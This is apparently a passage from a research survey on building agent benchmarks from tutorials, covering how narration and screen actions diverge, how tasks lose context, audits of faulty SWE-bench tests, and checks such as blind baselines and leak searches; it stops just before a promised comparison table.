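Researchers measured the mismatch between speech and picture years before anyone built agent benchmarks from tutorials. For *HowTo100M*, Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) collected 1.22 million narrated videos, mainly of physical jobs such as cooking, crafts and gardening. They cut the videos into 136 million clips, averaging about four seconds, and paired each with the words spoken during it. In a random sample of 400 pairs, 51% of the clips showed at least one object or action that the narrator mentioned. This standard is generous, since a clip passes if the narrator mentions a bowl and one is briefly visible.

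*Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video* (Han, Xie and Zisserman, 2022) applied a stricter standard to 80 of these videos, about ten hours in total. Only 30% of the narrators' sentences could be matched to anything shown at any point in the video. Only 15% were well aligned, meaning the narrator described an action while doing it. The rest included greetings, remarks about flavour, and steps described earlier or later than they were shown, or in a different order.

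*Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022) gives an example in which the narrator says "select the correct program" but the video doesn't demonstrate it. The instruction is clear enough without being shown. *What You Say Is What You Show* (2023) similarly distinguishes speech that is relevant to the picture from speech that describes an action the viewer can see. A sentence about why dough needs rest may be relevant to a shot of dough without describing any visible action.

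These figures are old, and they don't transfer directly to software tutorials. Someone recording their screen may describe each click more closely than a cook describes each movement. The figures also measure how much of the speech is shown in the video, while a builder who relies on transcripts mainly needs to know how much of the action is described aloud, which could be higher or lower. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that the words and actions in a video match, or that a narrator mentions each step as it happens.

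### Transcripts as guidance for agents

In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether transcripts help an agent while it works on a task. They searched YouTube for videos about OSWorld's everyday computer tasks and found at least one relevant video for 211 of 361 tasks, with an average of 3.6 per task. The agent, running GPT-5 mini, saw the current screen and could take up to 50 steps.

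In the full method, a model lists the presenter's actions in each video and divides them into short demonstrations, each with a stated goal. Before each step, the agent picks the most useful demonstration, if there is one, and receives its actions along with screenshots from the video.

| What the agent received | Success on the 211 tasks |
|---|---|
| No tutorial | 46.8% |
| A summary of written tutorials | 44.0% |
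| Video transcripts | 46.7% |
| Selected demonstrations with screenshots | 50.3% |
| Selected demonstrations without screenshots | 45.6% |
| One whole video with screenshots | 45.8% |

The transcripts made no difference, and the demonstrations helped only when they had screenshots. Liu and colleagues conclude that text can't convey all the useful information in a video. But pictures alone weren't enough, since the agent did no better with a whole video than without one. The transcripts weren't cut into short pieces in the same way, so their length may explain some of their disadvantage. The gain of 3.5 percentage points is only about seven tasks, which is close to what chance could produce.

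A second benchmark, WebArena, gives the overall result some support. Success on its website tasks was 47.3% without videos, 47.9% with transcripts and 51.5% with demonstrations. The effect of transcripts varied widely by site, however. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, transcripts alone raised success from 33.9% to 42.0%, close to the 44.1% reached with demonstrations. On a discussion site, transcripts lowered success from 60.2% to 53.6%.

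This experiment tests transcripts as guidance for agents, so it is only indirect evidence about using them to write tasks. A narrator may clearly state the tutorial's goal, which a task writer needs to know, without mentioning any of the clicks an agent needs to make. A transcript could also fail to help an agent because the agent already knew what it contained. Still, the result is consistent with the concern that important details are shown on screen but not spoken, and it is a reason to check transcript-based tasks against the video.

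### A cited source and a traced instruction

Written tutorials avoid the problem of silent clicks, but a task made from a web page can still drift from what the page teaches. Chang and colleagues spent about $5,700 using GPT-4.1 to produce their 351,000 procedures from web pages. The model first extracted a goal and a list of steps. A simple program then removed lists with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, and very repetitive ones. Next, the model filtered out procedures that were nonsensical, had no fixed order, or depended on a particular product or on clicking through a program's menus. In a separate sample of 140,000 tutorial pages, which had a lower yield than the main run, the model's filter cut the share of pages that survived from 70% to 24%.

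The model then rewrote what was left. Where a page offered a choice, the rewrite had to pick one option, and it had to turn each warning into a positive action or drop it. These changes make answers easier to grade, but they can remove part of the lesson. If the page says never to mix two cleaning products, the final procedure may omit that warning.

The model filtered and rewrote the procedures using only the goal and the steps, not the web page. It could therefore detect a step that made no sense, but not a sensible step that wasn't in the source. Chang and colleagues later used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each reference procedure in the evaluation set would reasonably achieve its goal, and it accepted 96.6%. This is evidence about correctness, not grounding, and it comes from the same model that produced the procedures. The figure also comes from a rather different kind of task than GameDevBench's,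 because on-screen procedures were excluded.

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 114 long computer tasks that combine work on the screen with typed commands. Its published index lists 174 web addresses behind the tasks, with 94 labelled as complaints from real users, on sites such as Stack Exchange, and 80 as reference material such as manuals. Of the 114 tasks, 91 have at least one complaint behind them. An independent reviewer checked each task, including whether its instruction was clear.

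The index is useful evidence that people have these problems, which is what the benchmark's builders wanted to show, but it is weaker evidence about any particular requirement. An address identifies a page but not the sentence that supports a given instruction, and a long manual could be cited for almost anything about a program. Each task has only about 1.5 addresses, while the best attempts took a median of 76 actions, so the builders must have supplied many details themselves. A page can also change after the builders cite it, unlike a stored quotation.

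A task can also share a tutorial's topic without asking for what the tutorial teaches. *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (2023) compares videos with steps from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and shows that the steps are often too generic to fit what happens in the video. Two tutorials on animating a character might likewise use different nodes and settings.

Many realistic jobs, though, don't match any single tutorial. *R-WoM* (2025) looked for official documentation with explicit instructions for the goals of OSWorld tasks and found it for 85 of 361 tasks. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, which describes the OSWorld-Tutorial dataset, also found that many OSWorld tasks require several tutorials together. Insisting on one supporting tutorial per task therefore produces well-grounded tasks but excludes jobs that people piece together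 from several sources. A task could reasonably draw on two tutorials, provided that each requirement still has its own supporting passage.

### The running animation

GameDevBench's variants are a difficult case for transcript-grounding. Suppose the tutorial makes a walking animation from the second row of a picture, and a variant asks for a running animation from the third, which the narrator never mentions. The variant would fail a strict reading of the repair checklist, although anyone who understood the lesson should be able to do it.

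A variant that asks for a running animation instead of the tutorial's walking one seems acceptable if the change needs no new method. The lesson teaches how to choose frames from a sheet and put them in order, and the running frames are on the same sheet. A builder can therefore cite the passage that teaches the method and the starting state that contains the running frames. A variant that blends smoothly from walking into running would fail this test, because blending is a different technique.

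Even the simple variant may require something that the tutorial didn't teach. If the narrator only says "select the second row", the viewer never learns how to tell a walking figure from a running one. Most people can do this without a lesson, but models often can't. The variant then tests both Godot skills from the tutorial and visual skills that the tutorial doesn't teach.

Two models can score about the same on the core tasks and very differently on the variants. Chi and colleagues report results for the core tasks and for the full benchmark, from which the variant results can be calculated. Without extra visual tools, GPT-5.4 Mini running in Codex passed 48.1% of the core tasks and 27.4% of the variants, while Gemini 3 Pro passed 48.7% and 51.4%. The comparison between core tasks and variants isn't exact, because some core tasks may have several variants and others none. But a builder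 who wants to report how well agents do what tutorials teach should probably give the two scores separately.

### How schools check tests against teaching

Schools have faced a similar question for decades. In the late 1970s, Florida began requiring students to pass a basic-skills test to get a high-school diploma, and students sued. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court ruled that the state couldn't withhold diplomas unless it showed that the test covered what its schools had actually taught, not just what was in the official curriculum. The state later gathered evidence from teachers and students, and the courts allowed the requirement.

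The court's distinction between an official curriculum and actual teaching is helpful here, although its main concern, fairness to the students, doesn't apply to an agent that never took the course. A finished project, like a curriculum, may include something that no lesson explains, such as a double jump, so the repository alone can't show that the tutorial taught it.

Norman Webb, an American education researcher, proposed criteria in 1997 for comparing a whole test with what students are supposed to learn. Reviewers commonly apply four of them, with these rough thresholds:

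- Each broad topic has at least six questions.
- At least half of a topic's questions are as demanding as the learning goals they test.
- The questions cover at least half of the goals within a topic.
- The questions are spread fairly evenly over the goals they cover.

Reviewers measure the last of these with an index, where *O* is the number of goals covered, *I*ₖ is the number of questions on goal *k*, and *H* is the total number of questions:

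balance = 1 − ½ Σ |1/*O* − *I*ₖ/*H*|

A test that covers its goals evenly has a balance of 1, and the usual minimum is 0.7. If a topic has two goals, building scenes and writing scripts, and nine of its ten tasks are about scenes, its balance is 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. The topic fails, even if a tutorial passage supports every instruction in its tasks.

GameDevBench has fewer than two core tasks per tutorial, so these criteria suit groups of tutorials on the same topic better than single tutorials. The crusader task would rate poorly on how demanding it is because it leaves out the lesson's calculation. Checking the balance of the whole benchmark would require knowing how the tutorials divide among skills. Chi and colleagues give this breakdown only for the tasks, of which 33.3% are in 2D graphics and 19.8% in gameplay logic.

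## When a task depends on context it does not supply

A task can match its tutorial line by line and still be impossible for someone who hasn't watched the tutorial. For example, the transcript may support an instruction to "use the same speed as before", but the instruction is useless to a solver who hasn't been told that speed.

A self-contained task is one that a solver can complete from the instruction and the starting state alone, without the tutorial or any other task. To check this, a builder can ask whether someone who knows the software but has never seen the tutorial could solve the task with just those two things.

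The question is slightly too lenient, because a person might pass by a lucky guess. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, propose a stricter standard for programming benchmarks. They imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. The task is fair only if every correct fix these developers might reasonably write would pass. If the tests require the unstated name *HeroSprite*, one developer in fifty might happen to choose it and solve the task, but most correct solutions would fail.

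### Why faithful tasks lose context

Teachers make tutorials for viewers who follow along from the beginning. A viewer who reaches minute twenty has the project as it stood at minute nineteen, remembers what the narrator said, and may have finished the earlier episodes. A solver given a task based on minute twenty has none of this unless the task builder supplies it.

Chi and colleagues told their drafting agent to keep tasks faithful to the tutorial and independent of each other. These aims conflict when a lesson relies on an earlier one. Suppose the second episode of a series sets the hero's speed to 300, and in the third the narrator gives an enemy "the same speed". The instruction "set the enemy's speed to 300" is self-contained, but nothing in the third episode's transcript supports the number, so a reviewer who reads only that transcript would call the instruction drift.

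The builder can often avoid the conflict by putting the context in the starting state. If the project already contains a hero with a speed of 300, the instruction can ask for an enemy that moves at the hero's speed, and the solver can look up the number. The starting state should resemble what a viewer would have at that point in the lesson. Recreating that state may take some work if the repository holds only the finished game.

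### Kinds of missing context

| What is missing | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The tutorial | "Animate the hero as shown in the video" | Describe the result |
| An earlier step or another task | "Connect the health bar you made earlier", when the project has no health bar | Add the health bar to the starting state |
| A file | "Use the frames in hero.png", when the picture isn't in the project | Include the picture |
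| The software version | "Add a KinematicBody2D", a Godot 3 node that Godot 4 calls CharacterBody2D | State the version and use its names |
| A name or convention | "Change the skybox", when three settings fit that description | Say which setting |
| A requirement found only in the tests | "Make the hero walk", when the tests also check for a jump | Add the jump to the instruction or remove it from the tests |

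The skybox example comes from the directions that Chi and colleagues gave their human reviewers.

Some of these gaps are easy to find by searching the instructions for words such as "video" and "earlier", which will turn up many references to the tutorial. A missing file is harder to notice because the reference solution has its own copy and passes, while the starting state fails as it should. Chi and colleagues list missing files among the common pitfalls in their drafting guide. A version mismatch matters less if the solver can run the program and check its version. Under the guide, the drafting agent must stop work on any project made for Godot 3.

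In other cases, only the tests show whether context is missing. GameDevBench's horror-game task has start, pause and restart menus. The instruction names five buttons and asks for "the appropriate buttons" in each menu. The button for resuming the game clearly belongs in the pause menu, but the one for quitting could reasonably go in all three. A sensible solver may fail if the tests check for one particular arrangement, but the wording is good enough if they only check that each button exists somewhere.

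### OpenAI's audits of faulty tests

The study of 41 GameDevBench drafts is too small to show how often each kind of gap occurs. Much larger audits exist for SWE-bench and its successors. These benchmarks are a reasonable comparison because they are also built from material written for another purpose, namely the issue reports, fixes and tests of real software projects.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The task is based on a bug report about a function that ignores one of its options. To pass, the agent must make the function issue a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent can't see. An agent is in much the same position when a task built from a tutorial depends on earlier remarks by the narrator that it hasn't heard.

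In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, three to a task. OpenAI counted a task as faulty if any of the three saw a serious problem. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had unclear descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI says the rule probably removed some good tasks too. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that remained.

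In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a second look at 138 of the 500 tasks. These were the ones that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found. They judged that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they required one particular way of writing the fix.
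- 18.8% had tests for functions that the description didn't request.
- 5.1% had other faults.

One of the tasks with narrow tests is to make Pylint, a program that checks Python code, show the types of variables in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the original fix but not in the task's description. A solver who writes the same function under another name gets an import error.

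One task from SymPy describes a single fault in a function, but its tests cover three because the original developers fixed all three at once. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The same problem can arise if a builder splits one tutorial lesson into three tasks and uses the finished project's tests for each one.

The 59.4% figure doesn't describe SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests make failure more likely. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If the engineers were right, this is a minimum, since some of the 362 tasks they didn't review may also have unfair tests that o3 passed by guessing or from memory. The share of faulty tasks among the failures also tends to rise as models improve, because a model that could solve every sound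 task would fail only on faulty ones.

Aggarwal and Hu estimated the rate for the whole benchmark by having two language models read each task's description and tests. Both models judged the tests unfairly strict in 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). On a separate set of tasks that people had already assessed, the pair caught 89% of the tasks with unfairly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones, so 23% is probably close to the true rate.

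OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro avoids the sampling problem by starting from all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five human engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI used these counts to estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the other 445 tasks.

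Only some of these faults are missing context. For 9.4% of the benchmark, human reviewers most often complained that the tests were too weak to reject an incomplete fix. That leaves about 25% where the main fault was something else, such as an overly strict test, an omitted requirement or a misleading description.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory may explain others.

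SWE-bench Pro's builders added a list of requirements to each task description to prevent unfair failures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that these lists often reveal details of the original fix that no test checks. Necessary details were still missing elsewhere. A commenter on the audit checked the full set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, saying they test a model's ability to "read maintainers' minds (or to have memorized them)".

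### Requests for files that don't exist

When a language model writes tasks, it may refer to things that don't exist in the task's environment. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, had this problem while generating 93,000 recorded attempts at desktop tasks for a training dataset rather than a benchmark. A model might write "open the Q3 report on the Desktop" when the desktop has no such file, or ask for an email from a computer with no mail program set up. Jung and colleagues warn that training on such tasks teaches a model "to invent state".

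Their remedy is to have the model state a few yes-or-no preconditions along with each task. For a task about adding a chart to a quarterly report, these might be whether Q3.xlsx is on the desktop and whether the spreadsheet program is installed. The same model, with a different prompt, then judges whether each condition holds, using a screenshot and the list of files and programs used to set up the computer. The list is needed because a file can be present without being visible on the screen. If any condition fails, the model gets these judgments and tries again.

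A builder could use the same method for tutorial-built tasks. The preconditions for animating the hero might be that hero.png is in the project, that it contains walking frames and that the computer has Godot 4. The method should work well for missing files and wrong versions, but it would probably miss "the same speed as before" unless the model that wrote the phrase also flagged it as needing explanation.

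Jung and colleagues don't report how many tasks the check rejected, and they used it for only part of the dataset. Training on the data raised a small model's success rate on OSWorld from 26.3% to 45.0%, but they didn't test how much of that gain came from the check.

### The same task from different starting states

A tutorial usually begins with the program in its default state, while real users often ask for help halfway through a job. In *WorldGUI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this difference. They took 111 tasks from YouTube tutorials on ten applications, such as Excel and the video player VLC. Annotators wrote short scripts that change the starting state, producing 500 more tasks with the same goals, and checked by hand that each was still solvable.

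Some scripts do part of the task in advance. For example, if the task begins with opening a menu, the script may have already opened it, and an agent that follows the tutorial's steps will close it by clicking it. Other scripts open an unrelated window or switch to a different tab.

The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.1, completed about 68% of the original tasks and 41% of the altered ones. People's completion rate fell much less, from about 92% to 84%. The altered tasks therefore usually contained enough information, and the agent's larger drop mostly reflects a weakness in reading the current state of the screen. It is fair to test for this weakness, but not to leave out a file the task requires, because even a skilled agent can't replace it.

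However, WorldGUI includes the tutorial video with every task, so it doesn't test whether the instructions are sufficient on their own. The agent used the video's subtitles, and the human participants had watched the video once. When Zhao and colleagues removed the subtitles in five applications, an agent's success rate fell from 42.9% to 28.6%. The subtitles may have supplied information missing from the instructions, or they may have taught the agent how to use the software. Testing people who already know the software, without showing them the videos, would help separate these explanations.

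### What a solver should already know

No instruction can explain everything, so the builder has to decide what to assume a competent person knows. One GameDevBench task has a rain effect whose drops trigger a splash. GPT-5.4 wrote the right setting with the right value but attached it to the rain's material instead of to the node that emits the rain. The instruction doesn't need to prevent this mistake, because Godot accepts the setting in only one place and anyone working in the editor would find it there.

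The starting state can also supply a convention. If every enemy in the project has an animation named *walk*, a developer would probably give the hero's animation the same name. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code so that they could separate reasonable ambiguity, which nearby code often resolves, from requirements that a solver could not infer.

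Aggarwal and Hu make a similar distinction by scoring tasks from 1 to 4, and they count only scores of 1 and 2 as fair. A task scores 1 if its tests check what the description states, and 2 if they add only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error. It scores 3 if the tests accept only one of several valid choices, and 4 if they depend on how the original developer wrote the fix.

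Habits that neither the software nor the project enforces are the hardest to judge. When a person adds an AnimatedSprite2D in Godot's editor, the editor automatically gives the new node that name. An agent that writes the scene file directly has to pick a name and might sensibly choose *Sprite*. A person would rarely fail a test that requires the default name, but the agent easily could.

Most agents getting an unstated detail right is only weak evidence that it is common knowledge. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks that human annotators had considered fair, one of them because its tests require an exact error message. Nearly all of the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard pass these tasks. The agents may share a convention with the original developers, or they may have memorized the original fix. Giving the task to several people who know the software but not the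 tutorial would be more informative. If they all make the same choice, the builder can leave it unstated.

Some cases will remain unclear. The two judges' scores differed by at least two points on 11% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A builder who is unsure can state the missing detail in the task if it is arbitrary, and otherwise loosen the test.

Narrators of beginner tutorials explain many things that a working developer already knows, such as why a character needs a collision shape. The task's instruction can fairly leave these out, and the task then tests whether the solver knows them.

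### Effects on scores

Missing context lowers scores for reasons unrelated to ability. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, after OpenAI removed the tasks its reviewers considered faulty. The remaining tasks were also somewhat easier, but OpenAI found that success rose even among tasks of similar difficulty.

Aggarwal and Hu measured the effect on newer systems. On average, the top 30 entries for SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the tasks with unfairly strict tests and 88% of the others. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 failed fixes with the new tests. Of these, 61% passed, which would raise the entries' scores by about 7 to 12 percentage points. These gains are probably too large, because looser tests can also accept wrong fixes. When they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged,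 29% of the failed fixes also passed.

Missing context can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's tasks omit essential context, and a model without outside knowledge fails them all. A model that solves 80% of the other tasks then scores 64% overall, and one that solves 75% scores 60%. But if the second model has memorized the tutorials behind half of the incomplete tasks and passes those, its score rises to 70%, ahead of the first model.

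Recall helps most when a task omits a detail that skill can't supply, such as the Django setting that GPT-5.2 remembered. If the task was built from a tutorial, the missing detail may be in a public video, and a model that learned the transcript in training could pass a task that a more skilled developer would fail.

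## Verification steps and the faults they catch

No single check catches all three of leakage, drift and missing context. Several checks are most useful for finding faults in the tests, which can be so strict that they reject good work or so weak that they accept bad work. It makes sense to start with the checks that a computer can run in seconds, because there is no point in asking anyone to solve a task whose reference solution fails.

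### Running the tests on the builder's own files

The builder runs the tests on the untouched starting state, which should fail, and on the reference solution, which should pass. GameDevBench (Chi et al.) puts these two runs at the top of its repair checklist. If the reference solution fails, either it or a test is wrong. If the starting state passes, a solver can pass by doing nothing.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests. An agent running GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The correct outcome is then an unchanged database, which an agent can also reach by doing nothing. A builder can't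 write a database check that fails the starting state of such a task, but could add a test of what the agent tells the customer.

A reference solution can also stop working later. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 tasks for the Chrome browser, which lowered one agent's measured success on those tasks by 28 percentage points. A new version of Godot might break tasks in the same way, so builders should repeat both runs before each evaluation.

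Neither run shows whether the tutorial supports the task or whether a solver has enough information.

### Comparing the instruction with the tutorial and the tests

Next, a reviewer traces each requirement to the tutorial. GameDevBench's checklist requires this for the transcript. The step catches added requirements, such as a jump the narrator never teaches. It doesn't catch missing context, because a phrase like "the same speed as before" may be the narrator's own words even if the task never states the speed. It may also encourage leaks, since an instruction copied from the tutorial, such as "select the second row", is very easy to trace.

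The reviewer then checks that every test matches an instruction and that every instruction has a test. Under the GameDevBench checklist, an agent writes each test next to the instruction it belongs to, then lists any instructions that no test covers. This catches tests that are unfair because they check for something the solver wasn't asked to do, as well as parts of the work that the solver could skip and still pass.

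A language model can do much of this checking by reading the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro, used an agent to compare each task's instruction, tests and reference solution without running anything. The agent looked for six patterns, including requirements that appear only in the tests, statements that the tests contradict, and solution details copied into the instruction. It flagged 161 of the 731 tasks, and a human auditor reviewed the flags.

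*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes a similar audit in which the model also estimates the probability that each fault is real and drops those it rates below 0.3. If a fault could lie in either the instruction or the reference solution, the model labels it an instruction fault. A builder who trusts that label could rewrite a correct instruction to fit a mistaken solution.

Matching instructions to tests can miss absent details. For example, an instruction to use "the same speed as before" matches a test of the speed but doesn't give the number the test requires. The GameDevBench checklist therefore also requires every assertion (each individual condition within a test) to have an exact basis in the instruction.

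This catches most missing context that affects the tests, but it encourages instructions that reveal too much of the solution. One of the checklist's examples of a clear instruction is to set a rectangle's size to `Vector2(screen_max_size, screen_max_size)`, which is unambiguous but is nearly the line of code the solver has to write.

### Trying other solutions

If a task has several solutions, the GameDevBench checklist requires tests that allow for them. The agent can also tick this item if it decides that only one solution exists and that the instruction makes that solution clear. It doesn't have to write a second solution, so a test that rejects an approach the agent didn't think of can go unnoticed.

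A stronger check is to write at least one correct solution that uses a different method, along with a few wrong ones, and run the tests on all of them. For the hero's walking animation, a useful wrong solution would have the right name and number of frames but show the hero jumping.

Zhu and colleagues describe two benchmarks in which wrong solutions would probably have exposed a weak test. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes the site's database pause and learns something from the delay. The test only checked the database's log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request, even if the database never paused. KernelBench tests code for graphics processors. Its tests varied the numbers but not the array shapes or memory layouts, and they overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage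 points.

### Solving the task without the tutorial

A fresh attempt can reveal gaps that the builder has read past many times. GameDevBench's human reviewers were to use a coding agent for this, in five steps:

1. Open the starting state and the reference solution in Godot's editor, and read the instruction.
2. Ask an agent to solve the task.
3. While it works, compare the tests with the instruction and fix any mismatch.
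4. Run the tests on the agent's work.
5. If the agent failed, show it the tests and ask what it missed and why.

Chi and colleagues told reviewers that their purpose was to find errors in the task, not to see whether it could be solved. The suggested question ends, "Did you miss it due to your mistake or were the instructions unclear?"

The protocol's third step has a gap. If the reviewer changes the instruction while the agent is working, the attempt no longer tests the final instruction, and the protocol doesn't call for another attempt.

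The failed agent's answer to the question is also weak evidence, because one of the two explanations it can choose from excuses it. An agent that has just read the tests may also make the opposite mistake, treating their requirements as obvious and accepting blame for missing something it couldn't have known. The directions describe agents as "sometimes good, sometimes bad at this". Reviewers ask only after a failure, so the answer can't reveal a pass that came from a leak, a weak test or a lucky guess.

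It would be safer for someone else to decide, using fixed criteria, whether the agent or the task is at fault. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a failure to the agent if the instruction clearly stated a requirement and the agent misread, ignored or forgot it. The task is at fault if the necessary information isn't in the instruction, the files or the standard knowledge of the field, or if the tests reject work that does what the instruction describes. In doubtful cases, the auditor imagines giving the instruction to five competent developers who can't see the tests.

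For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a separate language model read the record of each attempt and attributed each failure to the agent or to the task. It flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the earlier reading of instructions and tests hadn't flagged. When different agents fail in the same way, the task is likely to be at fault. In one task from the security scanner vuls, for example, the instruction was to fall back on the name of a program's directory. Two agent setups did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference solution removes the ending, a step the instruction doesn't mention.

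The two audits flagged 200 tasks in total, but the builders repaired or removed 480. At least 280 of those changes therefore did not come from the audits, so even a careful reading followed by a review of failures can leave much to fix.

### When one model family builds and attempts the tasks

A trial is less informative if the model solving the task tends to make the same choices as the model that drafted it. Models from the GPT-5 family drafted GameDevBench's tasks, and the reviewers could try them out with any agent. If a drafting model leaves out a node name that seems obvious, a related model may guess the name and pass. The reviewer then doesn't learn that the name is missing, and other models may fail the task in the evaluation.

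Chi and colleagues also evaluated GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the models used for drafting, so the drafts could have favoured them. The scores show no large advantage. With screenshots and video, GPT-5.4 passed 56.5% of the core tasks and Gemini 3 Pro 54.5%, a difference of three tasks. On the variants, which human reviewers made, Gemini 3 Pro led by about 53% to 48%. A small advantage for GPT models on GPT-drafted tasks could produce this pattern, but so could Gemini 3 Pro having better vision, since the variants demand more of it.

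A person who knows Godot but hasn't seen the tutorial would be a better trial solver. GameDevBench's reviewers couldn't fill this role because they looked at the reference solution first.

### Separately written tests

Tests often check for details that the instruction doesn't state, because the test writer knows the solution. In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had different agents write the instructions and the tests for desktop tasks, which they used to train a model rather than as a benchmark. One agent explored the computer, then wrote an instruction and a hidden list of success conditions. A second agent wrote the tests from these and could not change the instruction.

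The tests had to give the untouched computer a score of zero. Another model then graded each task's instruction and tests separately. A task with a poor instruction was discarded, while poor tests went back for repair. After filtering, 5,416 of 8,880 generated tasks remained, though some of those removed were near-duplicates rather than faulty tasks.

The separation is incomplete because the same agent writes the instruction and the hidden conditions. If that agent mentions a filename only in the conditions, the second agent may still test for that filename. Yang and colleagues also had no known correct final state to check most tests against, and they acknowledge that some tasks may not be feasible.

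A builder who starts from a tutorial's finished project has a reference solution. An agent could write tests from the instruction alone, and the builder could run them on that solution. If the solution fails, the instruction probably allows a reading that the builder didn't intend.

### Searching for leaks

*SkillsBench* compares agents with and without packaged guides, so a guide must not contain the answer to a task. An automated audit searches every guide for the task's filenames, constants and expected outputs, and for exact commands that solve the task. If it finds any, the builders reject the submission before human review.

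Builders of tutorial-based tasks could search the instruction and starting state for pieces of the reference solution. The search would catch a forgotten backup of the finished scene, or a comment such as "frames 9 to 16 go here". It would also flag names that the solver needs, so somebody would have to decide which matches are legitimate. It would probably miss a reworded hint such as "use the second row".

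A guide can pass the SkillsBench audit and still raise doubts about a task. On one task, a guide raised the average success rate from 1.9% to 94.4%. A review of the ten tasks with the largest gains found that their guides often supplied file-format details that the tests check. These details may be reusable expertise, but such a large gain could also mean that the task's instruction omits a format it should have stated.

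### Repeating the recorded solution

Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*, validate each task by reproducing its solution. They start with questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and have an agent make them harder. The agent explores the web and runs code, records every step, and then writes a question that those steps solve. A validator repeats each step, compares the result with the record, and checks the logic of the whole solution.

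One way to check a tutorial-built task is to carry out the tutorial's steps on the starting state. This can expose a missing picture or a missing step from an earlier episode. Testing the reference solution doesn't reveal these faults because that solution is already complete. If all the steps work but the result fails the tests, the task may require something the tutorial doesn't teach. But following the tutorial's steps doesn't show that a solver could work them out from the instruction.

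Guo and colleagues also try each question on a solver that hasn't seen the recorded path, and discard the question as too easy if the solver answers it. They discarded 42 of 165 questions this way in the first round. Ambiguous or impossible questions can pass this test along with hard ones. GPT-5-Mini's accuracy fell from 45.5% on the original questions to 26.0% on the first harder set, and faulty questions may account for some of that drop. Models from one family, Qwen3, wrote, validated and tried out the questions, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people didn't review all of them.

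Builders should be careful about discarding tasks because of their results. SkillsBench rejects tasks on which guides make no measurable difference. This probably makes guides look more useful on average than they are. An unexpectedly easy or hard task may have a leak or a missing detail, but builders should check before assuming so.

### Blind baselines and variants

A blind baseline is a run without an input that the task should require. If the solver still passes, the task doesn't need that input. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench is an extreme case, since it uses no input at all.

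A useful blind baseline for GameDevBench would replace the pictures with blank ones. The benchmark's reviewers judged 202 of the 333 tasks to be hard because of the visual understanding they require. But without extra visual tools, Gemini 3 Pro passed 52.5% of the hard tasks and 46.6% of the easy ones. The model may be unusually good with images, or the reviewers' difficulty ratings may not reflect how much a solver needs to see. The runs without screenshots don't distinguish between these explanations, because agents could still open the picture files.

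Running the crusader task with blank pictures might show that the filenames leak the answers. Each frame is a separate file, so if the filenames state the action and direction, an agent could fill in all 16 animations without looking at any drawings. A pass with blank pictures would reveal this, but a failure would mean little unless the same agent normally passes with the real ones.

Variants can help detect recall, and they also make it easy to check the tests, because the original task's reference solution should fail a variant's tests. For example, if a walking animation passes the tests for a running animation, the tests aren't checking the drawings. This check doesn't require a model, and GameDevBench already has 179 variants to try it on.

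Chi and colleagues tested whether two models had memorised the tutorials by giving them the first half of each of 117 transcripts and asking for the second half. Both models scored about 0.06 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences on which a perfect copy scores 1. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the narration word for word, but the test didn't cover the finished projects, which the reference solutions come from.

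### Faults and checks compared

The table shows which faults each check can catch. "Some" means that it catches them only in certain cases.

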